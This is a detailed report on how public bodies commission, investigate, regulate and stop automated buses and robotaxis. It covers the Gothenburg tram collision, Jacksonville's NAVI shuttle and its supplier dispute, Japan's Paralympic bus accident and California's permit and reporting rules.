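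Toyooka could stop the bus at once even though it had not chosen the vehicle and several companies stood between it and the software. Stopping also cost little, because the rides were free and the trial was short. A future pause may cost more, because in 2026 the transport ministry made its subsidy for automated transport conditional on a plan to reach Level 4 on the whole route by the 2027 financial year. The ministry may ask for the money back from projects that fall short. The City of Toyooka's reference material for bidders explains that the finance ministry had criticised some subsidised projects as far from a serious attempt at Level 4. Such a deadline discourages pointless trials, but it also gives subsidised cities a reason to cut investigations short.

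### The national investigation committee

In each of these cases, the public body that had commissioned the bus, or a company it had hired, investigated the accident. Japan also has a national committee that investigates accidents involving automated vehicles (自動運転車事故調査委員会). Like most accident investigators, it does not assign blame. An example of its work is *自動運転車事故調査報告書* (2023), on an accident in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Paralympics.

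On 26 August 2021, a Toyota bus operating at Level 2 automation was turning right at a junction without traffic lights when a visually impaired pedestrian stepped onto the crossing, hit the side of the bus and suffered a slight leg injury. The operator on board could tell the bus to start, slow down or stop, but could not steer or accelerate it. The committee concluded that the operator had slowed the bus too late, and it also examined how the junction was managed. Toyota had asked for traffic lights there, but after talks with the Games' organising committee it got traffic guides instead, and the parties never properly agreed how many there should be. The security company had taught its guides to hold back pedestrians, although pedestrians had priority at the crossing.

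These findings concern gaps between organisations, which a contractor investigating its own part of a project cannot easily see. The Japan Transport Safety Board found the same kind of gap behind the Yokohama accident. An outside body could ask similar questions about Hachioji, such as who was supposed to check the software and what each company believed the others had checked. The Tokyo government's published account covers only the technical causes.

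The committee's powers were limited, however. The transport ministry and the National Police Agency selected the accident for investigation partly because it had attracted so much publicity. A minor accident in a regional city, such as a scraped kerb, is unlikely to attract as much, even if it reveals a fault that many buses share. Witnesses took part voluntarily, and both the pedestrian and the traffic guide declined, so the committee could not establish whether the pedestrian had been aware of the bus. Much of its technical information came from Toyota, which had built the bus, operated the service and employed the driver.

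The driving system's sensor records from the moment of the accident, the most detailed evidence, were lost when the operator pressed the emergency stop. The system stored these records temporarily before copying them to a permanent device, and the emergency stop cut all power, to stop the bus in the shortest distance, before they could be copied. Data on the vehicle's movements and the operator's commands survived. Staff had pressed the emergency stop 45 times since early July, counting the accident itself, and each press could have erased records in the same way. The committee recommended that automated vehicles reliably record and keep the data an investigation needs. A public fleet operator can check this with a simple acceptance test, pressing the emergency stop and confirming that the log is complete.

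The investigation was also too slow to guide the decision to restart. The buses were running again on 31 August 2021, five days after the accident, and the committee published its report two years later. Its recommendations, which are not binding, included better operator training, a clear agreement on safety measures among everyone involved, and a review of the road-use permits that the police issue for such vehicles.

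## Gothenburg's self-driving bus line 169

On 25 May 2026, a tram in Gothenburg, Sweden, ran into the back of a self-driving bus about an hour after the bus had set off with its first passengers. By 3 July, less than six weeks later, the Swedish transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, had withdrawn the permit for the trial. In comparison, Japan's investigation committee took two years to report on the Paralympic bus.

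### Who ran the line

Västtrafik, the regional transport authority, is responsible for buses, ferries, trains and Gothenburg's trams, according to CiTTi Magazine, so both vehicles in the collision were part of its network. It ran the trial with the City of Gothenburg and the bus company Vy Buss, with funding from the Västra Götaland region, Brussels Signal (2026) reported. Vy operated line 169 under contract and held the trial permit. The Turkish manufacturer Karsan built the bus, an 8-metre electric e-ATAK for 52 passengers, and the Turkish-American software company Adastec supplied the driving system. A safety driver sat at the controls, and a host from the research institute RISE was also on board.

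Västtrafik first planned a 5-kilometre route through the Gårda district. *Gårda Autonom*, its web page about the trial, described a deliberately challenging setting with traffic lights, roundabouts and lane changes at up to 40 km/h. The route proved too complex for the technology. The partners moved the bus to a temporary 2.6-kilometre route between the square Gustaf Adolfs Torg and Chalmers, according to magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Swedish trade magazine Bussmagasinet. The bus drove in the city without passengers from March.

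### The Swedish trial permit

The ordinance *Förordning om dels fortsatt giltighet av förordningen (2017:309)* (Svensk författningssamling, 2020) contains Sweden's rules for such trials. An applicant must show that it can keep traffic safe throughout the trial and that the trial will not cause significant disruption. In a limited company, the managing director is normally responsible for complying with the permit. Transportstyrelsen must withdraw the permit if the grounds for it no longer hold or the holder breaks its conditions, unless there are special reasons not to.

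Under the same ordinance, whoever switches on the automated driving counts as the driver until it is off. If the safety driver on line 169 had switched it on, they were legally the driver when the software braked. In a paper on future rules, Transportstyrelsen judged uncertainty about responsibility and use to be the biggest obstacle to introducing automated vehicles in Sweden.

Transportstyrelsen's *Kompletterande upplysningar för ansökan om tillstånd för försöksverksamhet med automatiserade fordon* (2023) explains how the agency applies the ordinance. The trial must be at least as safe as the route is today. The company first gets a temporary permit, usually for about two weeks, to prepare the vehicle on the route. Officials then inspect the vehicle as it drives there, and the agency issues the full permit only if the result is satisfactory. The holder must report accidents immediately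 and submit an evaluation every year.

Line 169 depended on a driver on board to reduce the risks of a system that had not been proved safe. A company that uses a driver in this way must give evidence or arguments that the driver can react and intervene in time.

### Twelve metres

Vy investigated the collision itself, and The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises its findings. The bus was driving itself down Aschebergsgatan when an amphibious tour bus came the other way. The safety driver braked gently. When the tour bus passed near the middle of the road, the driving system braked hard, bringing the bus from 27 km/h to a standstill in 2.84 seconds. A tram following about 12 metres behind at 28 km/h struck the bus at roughly 22 km/h. Västtrafik's spokesman said the same day that nobody was hurt. Vy found no serious injuries, but passengers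 had gone to emergency care on their own initiative for a check-up.

The bus was moving at 27 km/h, or 7.5 metres per second, and stopped in 2.84 seconds, so its average deceleration was about 2.6 metres per second squared. That is slightly above the 2.4 that the European Commission's regulation sets for ordinary braking with standing passengers, and well below the 4 it allows for a safety stop. The regulation covers approved systems, not Swedish trials, so its figures serve only as a comparison. If the bus braked evenly, it travelled about 10.7 metres before it stopped.

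If the gap was 12 metres when the hard braking began, the tram driver therefore had that distance plus those 10.7 metres, or 22.7 metres in all. A tram at 28 km/h covers 7.8 metres for every second its driver takes to react, so a slower reaction means the tram must brake harder in the distance that remains.

| Tram driver's reaction time | Distance left for braking | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
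| 0.5 seconds | 18.8 m | 1.6 m/s² |
| 1 second | 14.9 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 seconds | 11.0 m | 2.8 m/s² |
| 2 seconds | 7.1 m | 4.3 m/s² |

A tram's ordinary brakes slow it at roughly 1 to 1.5 m/s², and its emergency brakes at nearly 3 m/s². An alert driver who went straight to the emergency brake could just have stopped in time, at some risk to standing passengers. With ordinary braking at 1.3 m/s² and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the tram would have needed about 24 metres to stop, twice the distance it had.

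The tram slowed by only 6 km/h before the impact, which suggests that its driver began to brake roughly two seconds after the bus did. The safety driver's light braking may have contributed to this delay, because if the brake lights were already on, the hard stop could at first have looked like continued gentle slowing.

### Fault and safety

Vy concluded that the tram had probably not kept enough distance, but that the hard braking may have disrupted traffic. Karsan accepted only the first conclusion. According to Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*, Karsan said the driving system had "functioned as designed" and appeared unrelated to the collision.

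Karsan may be right about both the tram and the software, but the system could still be unsafe on that street, because safety depends on how often people get hurt when a bus drives this way, not on which driver broke a rule. If a bus stops hard whenever an oncoming vehicle comes near the centre line, the vehicles behind will sometimes hit it, and their drivers will usually be to blame. Drivers ran into the back of Google's test cars in much the same way. The problem is worse with a tram behind, because it cannot swerve and takes longer to stop. The city's urban environment department (Stadsmiljöförvaltningen) and Västtrafik drew up Gothenburg's instructions for buses in regular service, *TRI-Buss* (2024), partly to prevent conflicts with trams.

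Braking may have been reasonable, because a tour bus that close to the centre line might have been about to cross it, and a head-on collision would probably have been worse than being hit from behind. One accident also cannot show that the system brakes too readily. A better measure would be the number of hard stops per kilometre, compared with ordinary buses on the same street. The bus had been driving in the city since March, and Västtrafik described a monitoring system that collected driving data, so the partners could probably have calculated this before they let passengers on.

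Two earlier Swedish collisions were much simpler. On 4 June 2021 a pickup reversed out of a parking space at Lindholmen, also in Gothenburg, into a Navya shuttle that was driving itself at about 16 km/h. The pickup's tow hook made a hole in the shuttle's fibreglass body. According to The Machine Record's *A reversing pickup hit Keolis's Navya autonomous shuttle*, Keolis, which ran the shuttle, reported to Transportstyrelsen that the pickup's driver had accepted responsibility. Three months earlier, in Barkarby near Stockholm, a driver who was not looking behind hit a self-driving bus parked at its stop, according to The Machine Record's *A driver who was not watching behind*.

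The parked bus did nothing to cause its collision, and nothing in Keolis's account suggests that its shuttle did either, though that account comes only from the operator. On Aschebergsgatan, however, the bus moved suddenly and the tram driver had to react. An accident log that records only which party was at fault would classify all three collisions the same way.

### What became public, and how

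Vy's report is detailed, but Vy was investigating its own service. The stopping time is given to a hundredth of a second, so it must come from a recording, most likely the log of Adastec's driving system. The tram's speed could have come from the tram's recorder or the bus's sensors. The Machine Record does not give the source of either figure, so it is unclear how far Vy relied on its supplier for them.

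An earlier test drive shows how much Vy relied on Adastec. On 23 October 2025, an incident on Underåsgatan during a low-speed drive on the Gårda route led to a damage claim. An Adastec technician and about six Vy employees were on board with the safety driver. Vy then asked Adastec how it could be sure that the problem lay only in obstacle avoidance, and whether the bus would be safe to run once its lidar, or laser scanner, had a new mount. The copy of the document that Transportstyrelsen released does not describe the incident, and its column for Adastec's answers is empty, according to The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg*. Adastec may have answered elsewhere, but Vy, the company responsible for the trial, could not judge for itself whether the bus was safe to use.

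The public can read these documents because Vy had to file them with Transportstyrelsen, a government agency. Under Sweden's principle of public access, anyone may ask an authority for the documents it holds. Transportstyrelsen may withhold business information if disclosure would probably harm the company. The company can mark the parts it considers secret, but the agency decides what to withhold, and anyone it refuses can appeal to a court. On 26 November 2026, six months after the tram collision, the agency released Vy's report on the accident.

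A transit authority, a journalist or a rival city can therefore see what a contractor told the regulator, even if the authority's contract gives it no right to the records. But they see only what the contractor filed, and the supplier can keep the raw log.

Reports filed with the regulator can also reveal problems other than accidents. The municipality of Trelleborg, in southern Sweden, tested a Navya bus from September 2022 to June 2023. The Machine Record's *Trelleborg's Navya self-driving bus line stopped for about five months* summarises the municipality's final report to Transportstyrelsen. The report lists trouble with charging and with working out the bus's position, which made the bus unsafe in traffic. Then Navya applied for reorganisation, and for a long time nobody could supply spare parts or repairs. A city considering the same bus could have learned all this from the regulator's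 files, without depending on the manufacturer.

### Why Transportstyrelsen withdrew the permit

*Självkörande buss krockade* (2026), a news agency story in Ålandstidningen that cites the newspaper Göteborgs-Posten, reported the withdrawal on 3 July. According to magyarbusz.info, Transportstyrelsen stressed that it had considered the application documents, route inspections and technical assessments as well as the accident. During the approval process, the agency had found weaknesses in how the bus behaved in certain traffic situations and in the safety driver's ability to intervene. Vy got its permit after making several changes, but the agency concluded from the collision that the risks remained.

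Vy's own investigation supported that conclusion. The company had already identified this kind of traffic situation in its risk assessments, and one of its most important safeguards was for the safety driver to take control, which the driver did not do on 25 May.

The timing makes it unfair to read this as a finding against the driver. Light braking was a sensible response to an oncoming tour bus. To prevent the collision, the driver would have had to predict that the software would brake too hard and take over before it did. Once the hard braking had begun, the driver had less than three seconds to decide that it was unnecessary and cancel it, while another vehicle passed close by. Transportstyrelsen's guidance gives the emergency stop button as an example of how a driver might take control, but pressing it on Aschebergsgatan would have stopped the bus just as abruptly in front of the tram.

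After the missed takeover, Transportstyrelsen concluded that Vy could no longer ensure safe conditions for the trial. It thus left responsibility with the permit holder instead of treating the event as one person's lapse. This is close to the opposite of a moral crumple zone, in which a human operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over.

The agency also deserves some criticism. It knew about the weak point before it granted the permit, and its guidance required Vy to show that the driver could compensate for it. Whatever evidence the agency accepted proved inadequate on the first day with passengers. A hard stop with a vehicle close behind is easy to stage on a test track without telling the driver when it will happen, and such a test would have measured how often the driver took over in time.

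The permit gave Transportstyrelsen authority over only the operator, much as Singapore's licence bound SMRT and not Thales. But the bus could not drive itself in Gothenburg without the permit, so the decision also stopped Karsan and Adastec's system there.

### The end of the city-centre trial

In July, Västtrafik said that it would decide the project's future after the summer holidays and that it saw limited scope for continuing. It later gave up the city-centre trial, according to *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss*, a Norwegian news item from Tu.no based on Göteborgs-Posten's reporting. Project leader Per Nyrenius said that traffic in central Gothenburg was too complex for current technology, and that the purpose of a pilot was to learn such things. Västtrafik hopes to continue testing in another form.

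That explanation is plausible, but it came late. The partners had already left the Gårda route because it was too complex and had chosen a replacement on a street with trams. Transportstyrelsen had allowed passengers on board until 31 July 2027, according to RTÉ, but the trial carried them for about an hour.

In spring 2026 the Norwegian road authority allowed the same model of bus to operate without a safety driver in Stavanger, on Norway's west coast, where Vy also runs it. Tu.no's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026) noted in July that this went ahead despite the accident in Sweden. The two decisions are compatible because the circumstances differed. Stavanger has no trams, and the Norwegian authority had more than three years of driving on one route to judge by, whereas the Swedish agency had only a few months on a route that had replaced another.

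## Jacksonville's automated shuttle service

The Jacksonville Transportation Authority (JTA), a public agency in Florida, opened an automated shuttle line called NAVI on 30 June 2025. NAVI has run for well over a year, while Gothenburg's line 169 carried passengers for about an hour. Its troubles came from a software supplier that wanted to leave the business and from a shortfall in JTA's budget. In September 2026 JTA announced that it would pause the service from 1 January 2027.

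### Who runs the vans

NAVI uses 14 electric Ford E-Transit vans on a 3.5-mile route with 12 stops between the business district and the stadium area, mostly along Bay Street. Each van seats nine passengers and carries ten cameras, seven radar units and four laser scanners. The driving system comes from Oxa, a British software company. Beep, which runs automated shuttles in several states, operates and maintains the vans under a five-year contract, according to a Beep press release (2025).

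JTA owns the control centre, where the vans also charge and undergo maintenance. According to JTA's own *U2C NAVI Case Study*, the centre monitors the vans continuously and can intervene remotely, which could mean anything from advising the person on board to stopping a van. The centre runs on AutonomOS, software for supervising automated fleets supplied by JTA's contractor, Beep. If JTA changed contractors, it would keep the building but might have to replace the software.

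Beep calls NAVI "fully autonomous", but Wilson (2026) points out in *Is America's 'First Autonomous Transit System' Really Dead?* that an attendant has sat behind the wheel of every van at all times. JTA describes the attendant's job as oversight, customer service and public trust. If the job includes watching the road and taking over at any moment, the vans are in practice running at Level 2, whatever the software could do alone, and the attendant is the person most exposed to blame after a crash.

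### The supplier that wanted to leave

JTA awarded the project in March 2022 to a team led by the construction company Balfour Beatty, with Beep as lead contractor for the automated vehicles, according to Mass Transit's *JTA awards U2C Phase 1 contract to Balfour Beatty* (2022). METRO Magazine described the method as "AV-DBOM", a version of design-build-operate-maintain, in which one team does all four jobs. This appeals to public bodies because they have one company to hold responsible. The magazine did not list Oxa, which makes the driving software, among the partners, so Oxa probably joined later.

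In autumn 2025 Balfour Beatty told JTA that Oxa was pulling out of passenger transport and would stop its service at the end of the year. JTA announced this just before its chief executive, Nat Ford, took questions from a special committee of the city council. Ford expected Balfour Beatty to find a new supplier and said that the city would not pay, according to Action News Jax's *Software issue could put the brakes on self-driving function of NAVI shuttles*. Changing suppliers could take up to six months, during which the attendants would have to drive.

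Balfour Beatty disagreed, saying that it had delivered the project and met its obligations, and that software maintenance was the responsibility of the vehicle operator, meaning Beep. It had still been helping JTA look for a solution, and it understood that JTA now had one. Two days later, Action News Jax's *JTA and NAVI contractor pointing fingers over responsibility for software solution* reported that JTA was reviewing the responsibilities of Balfour Beatty and of Beep and Oxa, which it called subcontractors.

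The public descriptions of the contracts do not show who was right. JTA's case study mentions a $36 million contract with Beep for operations, and Beep's press release mentions its own five-year contract, which fits Balfour Beatty's account. JTA's description of Beep as a subcontractor fits Nat Ford's account, since a main contractor is normally still responsible for the companies it hires. In the statements that Action News Jax published, neither side cited a contract clause, and the station was still trying to get a copy of the contract. The arrangement was meant to give JTA one responsible company, but within months of the service opening, JTA and Balfour Beatty were disputing which company that was.

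The software apparently lasted another year, as NAVI was still running in automated mode in 2026. That September, JTA's interim chief executive, Cleveland Ferguson, said the software was set to expire when the pause began. How JTA kept it running and who paid for it are not explained in the accounts of either date.

The dispute was about service and cost, but a supplier's departure is also a safety problem. Oxa is the company best able to explain why a van braked or swerved, and to correct a fault that a crash reveals. A transit authority whose supplier has left may have the logs but nobody who can interpret them. It may also be unable to tell whether the remaining vans share the fault, and would then have to either stop them all or keep running them without knowing.

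JTA owned vans from a large manufacturer that would be easy to maintain for years, but their automated driving system depended on a company that was leaving. Trelleborg had a milder version of this problem with Navya's spare parts. Osaka Metro had the opposite problem, with the bus rather than the driving technology, and managed it better because it could move that technology to another maker's bus.

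JTA learned of the departure months before the end of the year and estimated that the replacement would take half a year. A contract could prevent such a gap by requiring the software supplier to give at least as much notice as a replacement takes and to support the old version, including by analyzing incidents, until the new one is in service. Depositing the source code with a third party, another common protection for software buyers, would help less because a new team would need months to understand a driving system well enough to change it safely.

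### Indemnity and the power to stop

JTA's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Purchase Orders* (2021) require a supplier to indemnify JTA (cover its losses) for damage connected with the order, such as damage from defects that existed when the goods were shipped, the supplier's negligence or a breach of warranty. These terms apply to ordinary purchases, and the NAVI contract may differ.

This kind of wording suits a van better than driving software. A faulty axle is already faulty when the van arrives, but a software supplier changes its product for years after delivery, and an update can introduce a new fault. The error behind Hong Kong's signalling collision came from a change made during the project. The general part of JTA's clause is broad enough to cover such a case, but a contract for an automated driving system should explicitly cover updates and the cost of an unplanned return to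 manual driving.

An indemnity also protects a public body only if the company that gave it can pay, as Osaka Metro discovered when EV Motors Japan went out of business. JTA was in a stronger position in this respect because Balfour Beatty is a large construction group. This is one advantage of putting a large contractor between a public body and a small technology company, provided the contractor accepts responsibility.

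The attendant can take over one van, the control centre may be able to stop one or more, and JTA can withdraw the service, as it has decided to do. In November 2025 a city council member tried to cut off NAVI's funding, but JTA replied that the city could not revoke their funding agreement on its own, according to News4Jax's *If council member succeeds in pulling funding* (2025). The council could question Nat Ford in public, which made it a forum in Bovens's sense, but by JTA's reading it could not stop the service, even though local funds had paid for more than half of it.

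### What federal rules require

The main federal guidance is the Federal Transit Administration's *Official Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), which updates answers first published in 2019. It clarifies existing rules and does not have the force of law. It leaves several points that matter after an accident to the transit agency and its contracts.

| Subject | Federal position in 2026 | Who has to fill the gap |
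|---|---|---|
| Agency safety plan | 49 CFR Part 673 does not specifically address automated vehicles, but its general principles apply | The transit agency |
| Technical standards for automated buses | None, though research is under way | The agency and its vendor |
| Data ownership | No single model fits every project | The contract |
| Liability and insurance | The Federal Transit Administration does not directly regulate product liability | The agency, its insurer and state regulators |

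Part 673 requires a bus agency to manage safety systematically by finding hazards, reducing them and checking whether the measures work. The guidance advises agencies to address automation in their plans, identify its risks in advance, and use their normal procedures to check whether it has created new hazards. This advice is sound, but it depends on the agency being able to see the hazards. In the Hachioji crash, a bus steered by a target that was 22 seconds old, and an agency could not have found that flaw through its own observations. A safety plan for automated vans therefore needs the vendor's records and tests as well as the agency's.

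Under the guidance, agencies "should collect or have access to the data necessary" to oversee the service, whatever the contract provides. To oversee Beep, JTA needs to be able to read the records of a particular event, in a format it can use, before it decides whether the other vans should keep running. The guidance comes close to setting a minimum requirement, but "should" is only advice, and an agency that signed a contract without such access would not break a federal rule. An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, so the advice is most useful to cities that have not yet bought anything.

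When a company runs an automated service for a public body, federal rules generally require the on-board monitor and any remote operator to be in a drug and alcohol testing programme, although federally funded research pilots are exempt. The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to a contractor's service just as if the public body ran it, so the public body cannot contract away its duty to provide access to the van. The federal guidance contains no equally direct statement about the safety of the driving software.

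Disability rules also require transit workers to help passengers use ramps and wheelchair restraints, and the Federal Transit Administration is still researching whether robotic equipment could do this. An automated van may therefore need an attendant even if it no longer needs a driver. That attendant could look after passengers without being responsible for the steering, but only if the operator stops relying on the same person to step in when the automation fails.

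Vehicles must meet the national motor vehicle safety standards administered by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. NAVI's vans began as ordinary Fords with the usual controls. If a purpose-built vehicle does not meet the standards, its manufacturer can apply for an exemption to sell it, but a transit agency cannot. The buyer therefore has no control over anything that depends on the exemption.

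The Federal Transit Administration also tests new bus models that agencies buy with its money. An automated version of a model it has already tested usually needs only a partial test, and the administration is still considering whether automation requires separate tests. Passing the bus test is therefore much stronger evidence about the vehicle than about how the software drives it.

National statistics do not show how often attendants on automated buses take over from the software. Agencies report ridership and costs for automated buses in the same categories as for other buses, and they can tick an optional box to indicate that a fleet is automated. The Federal Transit Administration does not plan to expand its reporting on automation. A city that wanted takeover figures from elsewhere would have to ask each operator.

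JTA's other automated system, the Skyway, is a driverless monorail, a type of system covered by the rail oversight rule, Part 674. NAVI runs on an ordinary street instead of a guideway, so it falls outside the kind of state oversight that Washington's commission provides. In one respect this is backward, because a van in traffic meets many more hazards than a train on its own track.

### No incidents in 61,000 miles

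NAVI travelled more than 61,000 miles in automated mode in its first year without a safety incident "caused by the autonomous driving system", according to METRO Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026). A transport department official, Seval Oz, had called NAVI proof that automated public transport could operate safely as part of a real transit system. The record is encouraging but too short to support that much confidence.

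If the system causes incidents at random at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). With n at 61,000, that chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/61,000, so a system that caused an incident every 20,000 miles on average would still have a one in 20 chance of matching NAVI's year without an incident. This rate is the 95% upper bound, which means that the data are a poor fit for any higher rate but cannot rule out lower ones.

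American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that it did no worse, NAVI would need to drive about 1.5 million miles without an incident, which would take some 25 years at its first year's pace. The comparison is loose, because a safety incident may be too minor to report to the police, and city streets differ from the national average. But no reasonable adjustment would make the first year's mileage enough.

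NAVI's record looks better than Osaka Metro's, but the difference could be due to chance. The buses on Osaka's car-park line had one accident while driving themselves in about 13,000 kilometres, and NAVI had none that it attributed to the software in about 98,000. If both fleets had the same accident rate and had one accident between them, there would be about a 12% chance that it happened in Osaka.

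The claim covers incidents that the driving system caused, so somebody has to decide the cause of each incident. Beep, Oxa and JTA all had an interest in a good first year. After the tram hit the bus in Gothenburg, Karsan said that its system had functioned as designed, so a count of incidents caused by the driving system could have stayed at zero. A person was driving during Osaka's first accident, and only an investigation revealed its link to the automated system.

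If an attendant brakes in time to avoid a cyclist the software missed, no incident is counted. The record over 61,000 miles therefore reflects the software and the attendant together, and cannot show how the vans would have done with nobody at the wheel. Counts of collisions regardless of fault, interventions by an attendant or the control centre, and hard stops would be more informative. JTA could publish these per 1,000 miles without disclosing anything about how Oxa's software works.

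The vans were also nearly empty. They carried about 15,200 passengers that year, or one for every four automated miles. The route was only 3.5 miles long, so even if every passenger rode its full length, the vans averaged less than one passenger on board. Hard braking mostly hurts people inside the vehicle, so a busier service could have had more injuries with the same driving. The 61,000 miles amount to about 17,000 trips along the same route, so they are good evidence about Bay Street but much weaker evidence about the neighbourhoods where JTA hoped to extend the system.

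### Why JTA decided to pause the service

NAVI's ridership was low from the beginning. By the end of October 2025 it averaged 76 riders a day, compared with the 280 JTA had projected. Supporters, including Nat Ford and the mayor, Donna Deegan, said it was too early to judge because new hotels, museums and a university campus would bring more people downtown. But Action News Jax's *'Ready to pull the plug'* (2026) reported 8,242 riders from the opening to December and roughly 15% fewer in the next six months, although the outlet had also reported that JTA planned to make rides free from mid-December.

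In November 2025, local journalists alleged that JTA was paying employees to spend hours on the vans to raise its ridership figures. Wilson reports that JTA denied this and said the employees were there as ambassadors to help people get used to the service. Both accounts could be partly true, because employees who were there to help passengers would still have raised the figures if JTA counted them as riders.

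JTA supported the project well into 2026. When Nat Ford announced in July that he planned to leave, some council members hoped a new chief executive would drop NAVI, but JTA said it remained "fully committed" to it, according to Action News Jax's *City leaders hopeful new JTA leadership will pump the brakes on NAVI* (2026). In August, *Jacksonville’s NAVI Project Charts a New Course for Autonomous Public Transportation* (Roman, 2026) quoted JTA officials who presented the service as a model for other cities. Less than two weeks later, Ferguson, by then the interim chief executive, said "everything is on the table", including the $247 million planned for extending the automated network, according to Jacksonville Today (2026).

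City auditors found that JTA's projected deficit had grown from $2.25 million in March 2026 to $31.8 million in June, and by September the shortfall was $39 million. An earlier savings plan had included running NAVI every 12 minutes instead of every seven, which would save $1.72 million, according to the Jacksonville Daily Record's *JTA cutting services, increasing fares to make up for projected budget deficit*. On 17 September, JTA announced that it would cut up to 194 jobs, reduce bus services and halt the Skyway and NAVI, Jacksonville Today reported.

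According to a News4Jax report from that day, quoted in the forum thread *Let's Get Back to the Basics at JTA* (2026), NAVI's pause would start on 1 January 2027 and save about $487,000 a month. Ferguson also said that the vans would return to manual driving because the software was expiring. It is unclear how a paused service can also run manually, but the software's expiry probably made the decision easier, since JTA would have had to pay for a replacement during a financial crisis to keep NAVI automated.

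Critics blame NAVI for some of that crisis. The project cost $65 million, including $39.5 million from local funds. Ennis Davis, a Jacksonville planner, told Wilson that JTA could have kept the Skyway running and avoided layoffs if it had not insisted on being first with this technology. Rory Diamond, a council member, had argued for a year that the city should give up on an unproven system and choose something that already worked in other cities.

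NAVI appears to have been a modest part of JTA's annual shortfall. Pausing it saves $487,000 a month, or about $5.8 million a year, which is 15% of the $39 million shortfall. Auditors also found years of questionable budgeting, and a former finance chief told a council committee that JTA's finances were "a disaster" by July 2025. NAVI had only just opened then, so running the vans cannot have caused that.

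Davis's point about construction money is harder to dismiss. An agency cannot always spend construction money on drivers' wages, but in September JTA's board approved using $30 million set aside for major projects to pay its debts, so such money could sometimes be used for other purposes. At the first year's average ridership, $487,000 a month comes to about $380 per passenger, which is expensive.

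The investigations of JTA began over money, not safety. Florida's attorney general subpoenaed financial documents in September 2026, including statements about NAVI's ridership that could affect state funding, and in November the local state attorney also demanded records concerning NAVI. These prosecutors can compel JTA to produce documents, but if one of the vans had hurt somebody, the contracts would have determined much of what JTA itself could obtain from Beep and Oxa.

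### The cost of stopping

The pause may also cost JTA money. JTA built NAVI partly with federal and state money. Under the Federal Transit Administration's rules, the government keeps an interest in property bought with its grants, and a light-duty vehicle normally has to stay in service for at least four years or 100,000 miles. NAVI's vans will have run for 18 months when the pause begins. The minimum does not apply to some research projects, so whether JTA owes anything depends on the terms of its grants and on what happens to the vans. Osaka Metro faced a similar question when it gave up its subsidised buses.

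On 19 November JTA's board approved a recovery plan that postpones long-term construction. The Jacksonville Business Journal, quoted in the same forum thread, reported that JTA would ask its federal and state partners for relief without triggering repayment or penalties, an issue that matters most for the Skyway. The future of both systems was still undecided.

JTA's next fleet was meant to be 100 automated shuttles from the manufacturer Holon, for which Jacksonville has paid $40 million in advance. Holon was supposed to start building a factory in the city in 2026 but had not started by July. It said it was still committed to the factory but gave no new dates.

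## Cruise and Waymo permits in California

Robotaxis made 400,731 trips in San Francisco in December 2024, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). By comparison, Jacksonville's NAVI shuttles carried about 15,200 passengers in their first year. Private companies ran all of the San Francisco trips under licences from two state agencies. The city neither runs nor licenses the fleet, but its transport agencies have asked for more data and stricter permits.

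### Two permits

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits to operate autonomous vehicles. To carry passengers, a company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates it as a charter-party carrier, the legal category for limousines and other hired cars. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a ruling proposed in September, attributes this division to state law. The legislature made the DMV responsible for the safe operation of automated vehicles on public roads, while the CPUC already supervised companies that carry people for payment.

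A company moves through three DMV permits in sequence: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. In June 2025, 30 companies could test with a safety driver, six could test without one, and three could deploy. The CPUC has its own sequence of permits, and a company can charge fares only with the CPUC's deployment permit.

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, summarised in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Cars and other light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each testing phase. The company must also submit a safety case, a document setting out the evidence that its system is safe, and the DMV can ask outside experts to examine it. The law firm Covington, in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), notes that the rules do not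 define the "unreasonable risk" that would justify refusing a permit. This lets the DMV act on unforeseen dangers, but it makes permit decisions harder for companies to predict.

A deployment permit covers particular types of road, areas, hours and vehicles, and the company needs the DMV's approval before it changes any of them. The DMV approved a larger service area and a new vehicle for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. CPUC staff then approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan on 14 August 2026, in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Francisco and other cities have little control over robotaxis on their streets once the state has approved them.

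Airports have more authority over robotaxis than cities do. Waymo needs a permit or contract from the airport authority to serve the airports at San Francisco, San Jose, Palo Alto, San Carlos and Santa Monica. San Francisco owns its airport, so the city can set terms for robotaxis at the terminal kerb that it cannot set on city streets.

The new rules also allow public bodies and universities to run automated transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds (about 6.4 tonnes). This includes minibuses but not full-size city buses.

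### What the agencies learn, and when

A company with a deployment permit has to report to both agencies, mostly on its own vehicles' behaviour.

| Event | What the company sends | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The federal crash report | CPUC within one day, DMV by the federal deadline |
| Traffic violation seen by police | The officer's notice | DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent |
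| A car that gets stuck | A summary of all such cases | DMV and CPUC, every quarter |
| Miles driven | Totals | DMV and CPUC, every quarter |
| Any incident the DMV asks about | Answers, which may include video and the software version | DMV within a reasonable time, sooner if there may be an imminent hazard |

The California DMV's requirements come from its *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 rules, which relies on the federal Standing General Order for the content and timing of crash reports. The one-day deadline comes from an earlier decision by the CPUC (2024).

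Much of this reporting is new. According to the SFCTA, as recently as September 2025 a company with a DMV deployment permit did not have to report any data to the DMV under that permit, even mileage. The CPUC received counts of collisions and traffic citations, but until 2025 it did not require details of what it calls stoppage events, in which cars are "not moving when they should be". The agencies therefore knew more about crashes than about blocked streets, one of the city's main complaints.

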